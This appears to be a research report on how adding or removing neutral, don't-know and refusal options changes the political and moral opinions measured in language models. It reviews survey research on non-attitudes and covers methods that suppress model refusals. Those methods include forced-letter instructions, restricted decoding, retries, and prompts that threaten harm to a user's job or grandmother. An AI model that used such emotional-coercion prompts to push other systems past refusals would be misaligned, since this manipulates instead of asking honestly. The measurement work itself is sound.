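# How neutral, don't-know and refusal options change the opinions measured in language models

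## How answer options shape a measured stance

People now ask large language models political and moral questions. To find out which way a model leans on such questions, researchers have borrowed a method from opinion polling. They give the model a survey question with a fixed list of answers and record which one it picks. The answers on the list can affect the result. A model that picks "agree" when the only alternative is "disagree" may pick "neither" when that is also an option, and the two results would give readers different ideas of where the model stands.

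Polling questions are a practical way to measure a model's opinions. Specialists have already worked on the wording, thousands of people have answered them, and multiple-choice questions can be given to a model almost unchanged. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), who call this procedure the de facto standard, applied it to 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*.

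Here, an opinion is a pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about inner belief. This matches the usage in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), which treats any measured trait as a systematic pattern in responses and makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. Santurkar and colleagues add in a footnote that they do not take models to have opinions of their own, and that the answers reflect the people involved in designing them. A *stance* is the side a model's answers take on a contested question, as recorded by a given measurement, so two measurements can record different stances for the same model without either containing a mistake.

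### From a question to a score

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, divide evaluation into four stages: input, model, output and evaluation. The input is the prompt, the text the researcher sends to the model. Santurkar and colleagues wrote "Question", the survey question, a lettered list of answers ending in "Refused", and then "Answer:", so that the model would naturally continue with a letter. Other prompts add an instruction, such as the two-option prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which end by telling the model to respond with only "A" or "B". A second version lets the model reason at length before it names a letter.

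The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software around it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Random drawing can produce different answers to the same prompt. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, it will give "yes" about seven times in ten, and the "no" answers reflect the model's probabilities as much as the "yes" answers do. When the model reasons before it answers, a different word early on can also change the whole argument.

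Researchers can read a model's answer in two ways. One is to look at the probabilities of the answer letters, without having the model write a reply. For a question on how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, Santurkar and colleagues show log probabilities of −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the two remaining answers. Converting these to probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two. The other way is to let the model write a reply and then sort it into one of the listed answers by hand, by rule or with a second model.

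*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities can approximate how often each answer would turn up over many identical queries, provided that the answer is a single token. They can mislead when the reply opens with something other than an answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token, "As", is not an answer. Suppose that "As" has a probability of 97%, the letter A has 2% and the letter B has 1%. Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters gives a two-to-one majority for A, although the model would decline to answer in nearly every reply.

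How often do the readings part ways? Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared them on 414 of the Pew questions with six open-weight models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model the most probable letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time, and for the largest 13.3%. Refusals explained much of the gap, but a considerable part had nothing to do with them. Those models are long out of date and the larger ones did better, so the percentages say little about current systems. The choice of method still moves results, though. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tried eight ways of extracting a closed answer from models that were playing the part of human survey respondents. On German vote choice in 2017, allowing the model to output only valid answers raised accuracy by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with reading first-token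 probabilities. (Some of that is bookkeeping, since an invalid reply counted as a wrong one.)

Written replies also have the advantage that anyone can collect them, whereas many commercial providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected written replies from ten commercial models to questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running poll in some 30 countries. They asked each question 20 times at default settings. All 20 answers agreed on 77% of questions for Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 15% for DeepSeek V4. So if a model gives different answers when asked once with a midpoint and once without, researchers have to rule out that the answer would have changed anyway. The *churn floor* is the amount of change between two runs of the same model in the same format, and a claimed effect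 of the answer list has to exceed it.

Last comes the score. The usual step is to number the answers along the scale and do arithmetic on the numbers. Wightman and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer and compared it with each human respondent's:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answers on the scale

If the person chose 1 on a five-point scale and the model chose 2, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The average over questions and people measures how closely the model matches a population. This scoring favors midpoint answers, because a model that always answers 3 is never more than two points from anyone's answer and so cannot score below 0.6 on any question. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models that tended to answer at the midpoint, also had the two highest average scores. This does not prove that midpoint answers caused their high ranking,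 but it is a reason to check the answers before trusting the ranking.

### One statement in five formats

The European Social Survey includes the statement "The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels." A researcher could put it to a model in any of these forms:

| Format | Listed answers | How a reply can take no side |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides only | Agree / Disagree | Only by departing from the list |
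| With a midpoint | Agree / Neither agree nor disagree / Disagree | By placing itself between the sides |
| With "don't know" | Agree / Disagree / Don't know | By reporting no opinion or too little information |
| With "prefer not to answer" | Agree / Disagree / Prefer not to answer | By declining to say |
| Open question | None: "What do you think of this statement?" | In any words, which someone must then classify |

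The two-sided version is a *forced choice*, which is any format, instruction or scoring rule that leaves only answers that take a side. A four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", like the one on the Political Compass Test, a popular web quiz, is also a forced choice because it has no neutral midpoint. A scoring rule forces a choice if it rescales letter probabilities using only the letters for the two sides, even when the prompt listed a neutral, don't-know or refusal option.

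A *non-committal option* is any listed answer that takes neither side. The table has three: the *midpoint*, which is the middle answer on a scale; the *don't-know option*, which means having no opinion or not enough information; and the *refusal option*, which means declining to say. "Equal" and "it depends", which are common where a model has to choose between two outcomes, are also non-committal options. A *committed answer* is one that takes a side when a non-committal option is available, and the *commitment rate* is the share of all answers that are committed.

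Surveys of people show how these distinctions change a result. ARK's *European Social Survey* page gives figures for 2002, when the statement named the UK government: 66% agreed or agreed strongly, 16% disagreed or disagreed strongly, 13% neither agreed nor disagreed and 6% did not know. The commitment rate, the share who took a side, was about 82%. Support was 66% among all respondents and 80% among those who took a side. A 2015 survey in the catalogue of DataFirst, a South African data service, used the same statement and gave the midpoint, "Refused" and "Don't know" separate codes, so analysts could still tell them apart.

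Experiments on models often omit some of the neutral, don't-know and refusal options. Wightman and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 and labelled only the two ends, so the midpoint was an unlabelled 3 and there was no option for having no opinion. Models could still give an *unprompted refusal*, which is a reply that declines to answer when no listed option allows it. Refusals and other invalid replies together ranged from 0.8% of replies for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

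Researchers need to read refusals as well as count them, because models refuse for different reasons. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 declined a worldview survey because it would have to defend positions on deeply contested questions as though it had reason for confidence. In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined a questionnaire only when the prompt told it to answer as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It answered all 18 items under three other identities, so its objection was to the role. Recording both cases as "refused" would hide this difference. Wang and colleagues' refusal rate also hides such differences, because it combines unprompted refusals with choices of a listed "Refused" option.

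### What a non-committal answer can mean

A model might not take a side on the income statement for several reasons. Its answers might reflect a balanced view, in which the cases for and against redistribution are about equally strong, or it might have no view at all. It might lack information, because the statement does not name the country or the measures. Its developer may have trained it to stay out of political disputes, in which case we cannot infer from its answer which side it would otherwise take. Or its answer might depend on circumstances, so that it would agree where the gap between rich and poor is wide and disagree where the gap is already narrow.

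The listed options fit these cases unevenly. Someone who chooses "Prefer not to answer" may still have a very definite lean. Someone who chooses "It depends" may have firm conditions in mind, and would give a committed answer if the question specified them. The midpoint is the hardest to interpret. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, point out that people can truthfully say they neither agree nor disagree that the prime minister is doing a good job, either because they have no opinion or because they think the performance is middling. They asked British respondents who had chosen the midpoint on three obscure issues what they had meant, and between 13% and 25% said that their opinion was right in the middle. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, add that people may also choose the midpoint because they are unsure, do not care, mean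 "it depends", or want to avoid giving offence.

It matters which of these options a researcher lists, because respondents don't treat them as interchangeable. In *Scale sensitive response behavior*, Wetzelhütter randomly assigned 1,282 students in Austria to four groups, which answered the same questions with a midpoint, "don't know", both or neither. Adding "don't know" to a list that had a midpoint cut the use of the midpoint by 7 to 17 percentage points, while adding a midpoint to a list that had "don't know" cut the use of "don't know" by only 1 to 3. So some students chose the midpoint because they had no better option, while most of those who chose "don't know" meant it.

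Models may not divide among these options as people do, because embarrassment and fatigue, which explain a good deal of how people choose, have no obvious counterpart in a program. In Wightman and colleagues' experiment, the two models that favoured the midpoint were the one that refused most often and the one that refused least, which hints that the options are distinct for models too. Researchers nevertheless pool them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) combines "Equal Preference" and "Depends" into one neutrality rate, though it acknowledges that "Depends" is a valid stance on a complex moral question.

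### Two readings of a forced answer

Without non-committal options, most models take a side much of the time. One reading is that forcing a choice reveals a lean, meaning a steady pattern in the model's answers that the non-committal option covers up. This need not imply a hidden mind. The rival reading is that the model picks a side only because the format requires an answer, and that the answer reflects no lean. Survey researchers face the same problem with people, and call recorded answers with no real opinion behind them "non-attitudes".

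*To Compare, or Not to Compare (2026)* reports tests of social bias in which models could choose "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer". Models did use these options, but the balance between the two sides among the remaining answers rarely differed by more than five percentage points from the version in which they had to pick a side. This result would be expected if the models already leaned that way, but also if they favoured whichever answer came first, since that tendency would persist when the extra option was added.

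In contrast, *Mind the Gap* concludes that forced pairs may impose decisive preferences where a model has none. When the 24 models it tested could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But some models may give neutral answers because they choose a non-committal option whenever one is listed, even where it is plainly wrong. This report calls that tendency *option capture*. Such a model would look neutral on everything, including questions on which its other answers lean heavily to one side.

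The two readings predict different results. If the model has an unstated lean, that lean should stay the same when the order of the answers or the wording of the question changes, and it should also appear when the model writes freely. If the model has no lean, its answers should vary with these details. Which reading holds may depend on the question, since the same model could have a steady lean on adoption by same-sex couples and none on income differences.

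## What survey research found about people without an opinion

A person who answers "agree" to a survey question may have held that view for years or just made it up, and both answers are recorded as "agree". Pollsters faced this problem long before anyone surveyed language models. To find out how often people make up answers, researchers have asked them about things that do not exist.

### Opinions on invented topics

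The best-known case also has the weakest evidence. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% of the Americans in his survey had an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had invented. Respondents could call it a good move for the United States, leave it to the individual states, accept it for foreign countries only, or say that it had no value, but they were not offered "don't know". Gill did not report how many people he had surveyed or how hard the interviewers had pressed them. Decades later, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for records of the poll, found none, and concluded that the story was an anecdote.

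In proper experiments published from 1980 on, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was also fictional. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Only about one in ten did when interviewers first used a *filter*, an explicit chance to say they had no opinion. In one experiment, according to HuffPost, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24% to 4%. So most of these opinions appeared only because people had no easy way to avoid giving one.

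Later reruns put the question online, without an interviewer. In 2013 HuffPost and the polling company YouGov listed "unsure" as an answer, and 15% of Americans still took a side, with 9% for repeal and 6% against. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, in the *Spectator*, reported a British version that found 9% on each side. When the American pollsters told other respondents that President Obama wanted the repeal, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed with it. When they named the Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Since these respondents had no view on the act itself, many answered from their view of the politicians named. An answer can therefore give information about a respondent without measuring an opinion on the topic of the question.

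Schuman and Presser thought that people pick up hints even when nobody has deliberately included any. When they asked about two real but very obscure American bills, they heard respondents guess aloud at what the bills might be. In their account, called *imputed meaning*, people infer what an unfamiliar topic probably is and answer honestly on that basis.

In face-to-face interviews in 2006, Sturgis and Smith asked Britons about two imaginary bills with borrowed titles. Respondents answered on a five-point scale with a midpoint and no listed "don't know" option. 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill, while between a fifth and a quarter chose the midpoint. Those who took a side backed the monetary bill by two to one and split evenly on the agricultural one. Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to back the agricultural bill,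 perhaps because the name made them think of aid to poor countries, which was in the news. People who said they were interested in politics took a side more often, while people who knew more about politics did so less often, although the result for knowledge was statistically reliable for only one of the bills.

Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, doubt that respondents put in that much effort. They suspect that respondents *satisfice*, giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out their own. A careful respondent understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgment and fits it to the listed answers. Satisficers rush or skip the search and the judgment. They may choose at random, but they may also agree with everything or avoid the extremes, so a lopsided result on an invented topic does not prove that anyone thought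 about it.

A survey in Germany asked 1,288 people whether their opinion of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative, and timed each answer. Six of the organisations were invented, including the World Space Agency and the Coastal Aid Agency. People were more likely to give an opinion on an invented organisation when they answered faster, which fits satisficing (giving an acceptable answer with little effort) better than careful guesswork. Offering a random part of the sample a "don't know" option greatly reduced these opinions. However, I don't think the timing proves that people chose at random.

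 "Coastal Aid Agency" has a benevolent ring, and anyone can form a good impression of it in a second.

### Coin flips and mixed considerations

People may also answer questions about real topics without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, yet the national totals hardly moved. In papers published in 1964 and 1970, he argued that a large part of the public had no opinion on some of these issues and chose answers as if by tossing a coin. He called these answers non-attitudes.

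Suppose that 60 people in 100 have fixed opinions and the other 40 toss a coin at each interview. About 20 of the 40 will give a different answer the second time, ten in each direction, so the totals stay the same. About 20 will also differ between the first interview and the third, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. If people were gradually changing their minds, more of them would have moved by the third interview than by the second. Converse also allowed for a biased coin, where the answers are still random but favor one side.

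John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in 1992. They argued that most people have a mixture of considerations on an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. For example, someone who hears the statement about reducing income differences might have ten relevant thoughts, seven in favour (the gap is unfair, a cousin can't pay the rent) and three against (taxes are high already). If the first thought that comes to mind decides the answer, this person agrees 70% of the time. Two interviews will then produce different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), compared with 50% if the person answered by flipping a fair coin.

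Over two or three interviews, a person with a definite lean and a person with none can thus look almost equally unstable. Their averages over many interviews would be 70% and 50%, but a pollster can't ask someone the same question a hundred times and expect independent answers. The theory also explains why wording matters, since it can bring one consideration to mind ahead of another. On this view, an unstable answer is a sample of the considerations a person really holds, and should not be read as either a settled opinion or noise.

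### Taking the middle away

Schuman and Presser's usual method was the *split-ballot experiment*, in which researchers divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of a question. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the version. Using this method, they found that many people say "don't know" when that option is offered and take a side when it is not. They called these people floaters. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports that Schuman and Presser considered their own understanding of floaters rudimentary.

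Survey experiments also tested the effect of offering a middle answer. They asked, for example, whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay the same, and whether American foreign aid was too high, too low or about right. More people chose the middle answer when the question offered it. *Middle alternatives revisited*, which reviews these experiments, reports that leaving it out had little effect on how the remaining answers divided between the sides. People who would have chosen the middle seemed to spread over the other answers in about the same proportions as everyone else. A repeat of the experiment by post gave similar results. Graham Kalton and colleagues (1980) and Bishop (1987) did find changes in the balance, but they were not large or consistent in direction.

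The stable ratio between the two sides is the closest thing in the human evidence to a test of whether forcing a choice distorts the result. It looks reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how lopsided the question was to begin with. Suppose 40 people in 100 take one side, 35 take the other and 25 choose the midpoint. The first side has 53.3% of those who took a side. If the midpoint were removed and all 25 chose a side at random, the first side would end up with 52.5% on average. That change of less than one point is far below the sampling error of a poll of a thousand people. But if the original split was 60 to 15, random choices would bring the leading side down from 80% to 72.5%, and a decent poll would detect that. So on an evenly divided question, we'd see a stable ratio whether the forced answers were opinions or noise.

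*Middle alternatives revisited* explains a second difficulty. The totals from a split ballot cannot show whether omitting the midpoint forces neutral people to pick a side, or whether offering it lets people with a lean avoid the effort of choosing.

Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2009) asked people who chose the midpoint of a scale whether they leaned one way or the other. Counting the leaners with the side they named made the scale worse at predicting other answers that should go with the attitude. The researchers concluded that people who had put themselves at the midpoint belonged there. This is evidence against the idea that pressing people to choose a side reveals a hidden lean, at least for the eight attitudes they measured, but it doesn't show whether those people were neutral or had no opinion.

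The midpoints in the older experiments described an actual policy, such as keeping the law as it is. "Neither agree nor disagree" is an easier answer for someone with no opinion because it doesn't describe a policy. Researchers use the term *opinion floating* for when people with no opinion choose some other answer, often the midpoint, because "don't know" is not listed. Later work has looked for the same thing in models. Schuman and Presser's experiments found only a slight effect. Offering a midpoint lowered "don't know" answers by about two percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant.

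### The dispute over offering a way out

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) argued in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* that offering a no-opinion option to keep people from inventing answers does harm. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the people most attracted to these options were those with the least education, which they used as a measure of cognitive skill. Offering them did not improve the quality of the remaining answers, as it should have if the options only removed empty answers. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the options let people skip the work of reporting opinions they do have. Many survey organisations followed their advice and stopped listing "don't know".

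The education result is inconclusive by itself. People with less schooling may be more inclined to save effort, but they may also have heard less about the issue and have no opinion to report. The argument relies more on the finding about quality, which comes from in-person and telephone interviews around 1990, where respondents could still say "don't know" even when it was not a listed option.

*Middle alternatives revisited* reports that few of the Britons who chose a midpoint on three obscure issues said their opinion was in the middle. Between 53% and 66% said they had no opinion, and most of the rest gave explanations that meant the same thing, so roughly seven or eight in every ten midpoint answers were hidden don't-knows. Laziness doesn't explain this very well, because on the question about the European Commission, 46% of the people who gave hidden don't-knows said they were fairly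 or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said "don't know". Sturgis and colleagues infer that people who feel they ought to have an opinion use the midpoint to save face.

Would these people have said "don't know" if it had been on the card? The researchers repeated two of the questions with 2,084 new respondents and listed it for a random half. The results, before any follow-up, were:

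| Question | "Don't know" | Took a side | Midpoint | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, not listed | 24% | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| European Commission, listed | 31% | 45% | 24% | 21% |
| Genetically modified food, not listed | 22% | 51% | 28% | 39% |
| Genetically modified food, listed | 22% | 53% | 25% | 39% |

On the European Commission, nearly all the extra don't-knows came from people who would otherwise have taken a side, and the midpoint barely shrank. On genetically modified food, listing the option changed almost nothing. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a "don't know" option will clean up the midpoint. It also conflicts with the Austrian student experiment in the previous section, where the option drew off a good many midpoint answers. (The Austrians were students and the Britons were talking to an interviewer, so saving face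 may have mattered more to the Britons.)

The last column shows a test of the coin-flip account. If people without an opinion had been picking answers at random, removing them should leave a more lopsided split. On the European Commission, the positive share fell from 26% to 21%, but so few people were positive that this could easily be chance. On genetically modified food, the split did not change.

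Sturgis and colleagues advise keeping a midpoint, asking people what they meant by it, and testing clearer labels than "neither/nor". The label does seem to affect how many people choose the midpoint. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, asked members of a German panel whether they trusted others easily. Between 30% and 33% chose the midpoint when it was labelled "it depends", compared with 16% when it was labelled "neither/nor". The other labels also changed slightly, so the midpoint label may not explain the whole difference. Fewer than 3% chose "don't know" under either version, presumably because the questions were about the respondents' own personalities, on which most people have something to say.

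People may also say "don't know" to hide a view they would rather not state. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in 2004 that some people with socially unacceptable opinions on racial integration did this. The missing answers then come mostly from one side. If 45 people in 100 support a policy, 35 oppose it and 20 say "don't know", support is 56% among those who took a side. But if 15 of the 20 are opponents and 5 are supporters, the public is evenly divided. Here the "don't know" option makes the figure misleading. A forced choice would be more accurate if people answered it honestly, but embarrassment might lead an opponent to pick "support" instead.

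### People who cannot say "don't know"

The most thorough recent test comes from Elkjær and Wlezien, who registered their predictions in advance and surveyed 4,810 Americans online. The survey offered two sides to choose from on each of eight policies. A random half of the respondents could also answer "don't know". The researchers told the other half they could skip any question, but this group did so only 10 times in 19,240. With "don't know" on the list, people declined to take a side 2,868 times, or 15%, so permission to skip evidently does not replace a listed option.

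For the public as a whole, leaving out "don't know" changed the balance between support and opposition very little. Support across the eight policies averaged 67.3% of all respondents without the option and 58.8% with it, a difference large enough to turn some majorities into minorities. But among people who took a side, the split moved by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. Only the question on COVID vaccine mandates showed a statistically reliable shift, of three points. Satisficing would predict such a small overall change in the split, which also agrees with Schuman and Presser's result on midpoints.

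Offering "don't know" did matter for the least informed respondents, although the average hides this. Elkjær and Wlezien also gave a five-question political quiz and looked separately at the 18% who got no more than one answer right. On the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth that few people understand, these respondents split almost evenly when they had to choose. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still took a side wanted to keep the tax, so forcing an answer had hidden a clear majority against it. Forcing an answer also moved this group toward an even split on abortion (by 7.2 points) and an infrastructure bill (by 5.6 points), while the best-informed respondents hardly moved. These three reliable results out of eight policies are more than chance would usually produce, but they don't establish a general rule, and on three others the least informed did not shift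 in the predicted direction.

People who weren't offered "don't know" were less sure of their answers than people who were, by a fifth of a standard deviation on average and by three fifths on the estate tax. This makes it less likely that an even split among those who would have said "don't know" reflects real views that happened to be evenly divided. One respondent was asked the estate tax question twice, first with "don't know" and later without it, and wrote to the researchers to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

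### Predictions for any respondent

Each explanation of why people give non-committal answers predicts a different change in responses when that option is removed. These predictions are about patterns of answers, so researchers can test them on language models, even though a model has no embarrassment to avoid.

| What lies behind the non-committal answer | Effect of removing the option on the balance between sides | Answers when the question comes again |
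|---|---|---|
| No opinion, random choice | Moves toward an even split | Change as often as coin tosses |
| No opinion, guess from the wording | Moves toward whatever the wording suggests | Steady until the wording changes |
| Mixed considerations | Moves toward the respondent's own mixture | Vary, but average out to the same lean |
| An opinion, withheld to save effort | Stays the same if both sides save effort equally | Steady |
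| An opinion, withheld because it is unwelcome | Moves toward the unwelcome side | Steady if the respondent answers honestly |

Researchers cannot tell which row is right from the balance of answers alone, especially on an evenly divided question, where answers chosen by coin toss barely change the balance. Lopsided questions are a much better test, and so are obscure ones, because the evidence from people suggests that forced answers go wrong mainly when the respondent knows little about the subject. A researcher who tests only famous controversies may find no distortion and wrongly conclude that there is none elsewhere.

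Repeating a question helps to distinguish random choice from a mixture of considerations, but only with enough repeats to compare averages. Consistent answers are not enough to show that someone has an opinion, so the researcher also has to vary the wording and the order of the answer options.

Questions about invented topics provide a baseline, because any lean in the answers cannot reflect opinions about the topic. Britons who took a side on the imaginary Monetary Control Bill favoured it by two to one. The same result for a real but equally obscure bill would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had a view of it.

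## Forcing an answer through instructions and scoring

A language model can refuse to answer even when the only options listed are "agree" and "disagree". Researchers can keep such refusals out of their results in ways that the list of options doesn't show, so two studies can print the same question with the same options even though only one let the model decline.

### Four ways to remove a refusal

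The simplest way to force an answer is to list the options in the prompt and tell the model that it must pick one, or that it must reply with only a letter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found in two small models that listing options left many refusals in place, but that the instruction to reply with only a letter removed most of them.

Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the instruction on the Pew questions, and stricter wording generally produced fewer refusals. One version included a sample question, meant only to show the format, that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, C was the most probable first letter about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 chat model, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without a sample.

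Researchers can also restrict decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software sets the probability of any token that doesn't fit a listed answer to zero, so a reply such as "I'd rather not say" cannot appear. Ahnert and colleagues tested a version in which the model first fills one field with free reasoning and then a second field that accepts only a listed answer. A model could explain in the first field why it takes no side, but it would still have to name one in the second. In their open-ended methods, the model writes freely, but the same model then has to assign its text to one of the listed answers. If the list has no non-committal option, a reply that declined to answer is recorded as taking a side.

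Restricted methods did best overall, but only at predicting people's answers, where a refusal counts as a failed prediction. A refusal is part of the result when the aim is to measure the model's own stance.

Reading only the probabilities of the answer letters removes refusals at the scoring stage. Santurkar and colleagues listed "Refused" in their prompts but, as Wang and colleagues point out, excluded it when they read the probabilities. The stance they recorded therefore always came from the other options. *Look at the Text* (2024) describes a model that refused, in its written answers, all 895 questions in one category of a knowledge test. The first-token scores alone would not have revealed these refusals.

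The last way to force an answer is to ask again. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the researchers resubmitted prompts that had produced a refusal or an unreadable answer up to five more times before dropping them. They took their refusal rates from the first attempt, so readers can see how much the retries hid. Even a model that declines 80% of the time will give at least one usable answer within six attempts on 74% of prompts (1 − 0.8⁶), if each attempt is independent.

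Restricted decoding, letter probabilities and retries often amount to the same calculation. Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal 80% of the time, the letter A 15% of the time and B 5% of the time. Restricting decoding to the two letters, rescaling their probabilities and repeating the question until the model answers all give A a 75% share, because A has 15 of the 20 percentage points that remain without the refusals. (This assumes single-letter answers drawn at random. With greedy decoding, the restricted version gives A every time.) All three methods leave out the refusals and report the other 20% of replies as if they were the whole.

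An instruction to choose works differently. It changes the prompt and therefore all three probabilities, so the new split between A and B can't be calculated from the old one.

### The Political Compass Test without force

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied how common it was to force models to choose an answer, and how models responded when they weren't forced. They used the Political Compass Test, a web quiz of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four answer options and no midpoint. The test places respondents on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

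A literature search in February 2024 found 12 papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers, though some did not publish the wording. The other two let models write freely and then sorted the text into "agree" or "disagree", so arguably all 12 forced a choice between the two sides at some stage. One paper described its approach as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Only three of the 12 had tested whether changing the prompt changed their results.

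Röttger and colleagues then gave the quiz to ten models, listing the four answers but not telling the model to choose one. They counted a reply as valid only if it picked a single answer. This unforced version was the first of five, each of which pushed harder for an answer. In the second, they told the model to answer only with the label, and in the third they added that it had to pick one of the four options. In the fourth, they told the model that the user would lose their job if it didn't, and in the fifth that the user's grandmother would die as well.

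| Model | Valid answers without force | What happened under force |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or no valid answers at any level |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None, and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 chat, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with the threats |
| Zephyr | None | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
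| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid at every level |

More forceful instructions did not reliably produce more answers, and an instruction that worked on one model failed on another. Using the same forceful prompt on all ten models would have produced complete results for one Mistral model and almost none for GPT-4. These rates measure only whether a model answered, not whether a threat about someone's grandmother makes its answers more left-wing than a plain instruction does.

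All ten models date from 2023, so the rates are of historical interest. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies, spread evenly over the ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Of the 100 replies, 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and 6 refused to provide an answer. The remaining 9 did none of these three. The refusal rate among these replies could therefore be 6% or 95%, depending on whether a disclaimer counts as a refusal. Scoring only valid answers also discards the 22 one-sided replies, even though a reader could see a lean in them.

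Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it picks does not justify conclusions about the model. Their results don't fully support this claim, since a model might decline by default and still lean the same way whenever it answers. Their other experiments give more direct reasons to doubt such conclusions, though they cover only GPT-3.5 and one Mistral model. Across ten slightly different wordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Each model's most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the quiz's own 2020 placements.

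In the last experiment, the models wrote a text about each statement, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, instead of choosing from a list of answers. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched those of human readers on at least 99% of a sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. The same happened with Mistral on 23 statements.

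The writing prompts also told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, so this result does not prove that forced answers differ from free ones, though people often cite it for that claim. The format and the task changed, but the pressure to pick a side stayed. In addition, every reversal went from agreement to disagreement. If the list had been distorting a set of political opinions, one would expect at least a few reversals in each direction. A general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against statements in essays, would explain the pattern better.

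### How often newer models take a side

Most newer models choose a position when told to. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, asked five models about 107 American controversies and four more models about the ten most divisive of these. The prompts required them to choose one of two positions. Most models hardly ever refused (0.2% on average), but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, including 83.3% on gun control and 37.8% on abortion. Its refusals disappeared when the prompt also contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. A researcher who adds a background paragraph for clarity could therefore make such a model choose a side.

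Background text can lower or raise a model's refusal rate, even when the prompt demands a yes or no. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums and told them to reply with exactly "yes" or "no". Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when the prompt contained only a short German summary, but 13% of the time when it contained the full government booklet. Grok refused less than 9% of the short German questions, but 22% to 27% of those with longer texts.

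In the same study, one result depended heavily on how refusals were counted. Mistral voted "yes" on 17% of the German questions and 82% of those in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% covers only about 28 answers. If every refusal had been a "no", the figure would be about 48%. That is still far above 17%, so the language probably made a difference, but a much smaller one than the gap between 17% and 82% suggests.

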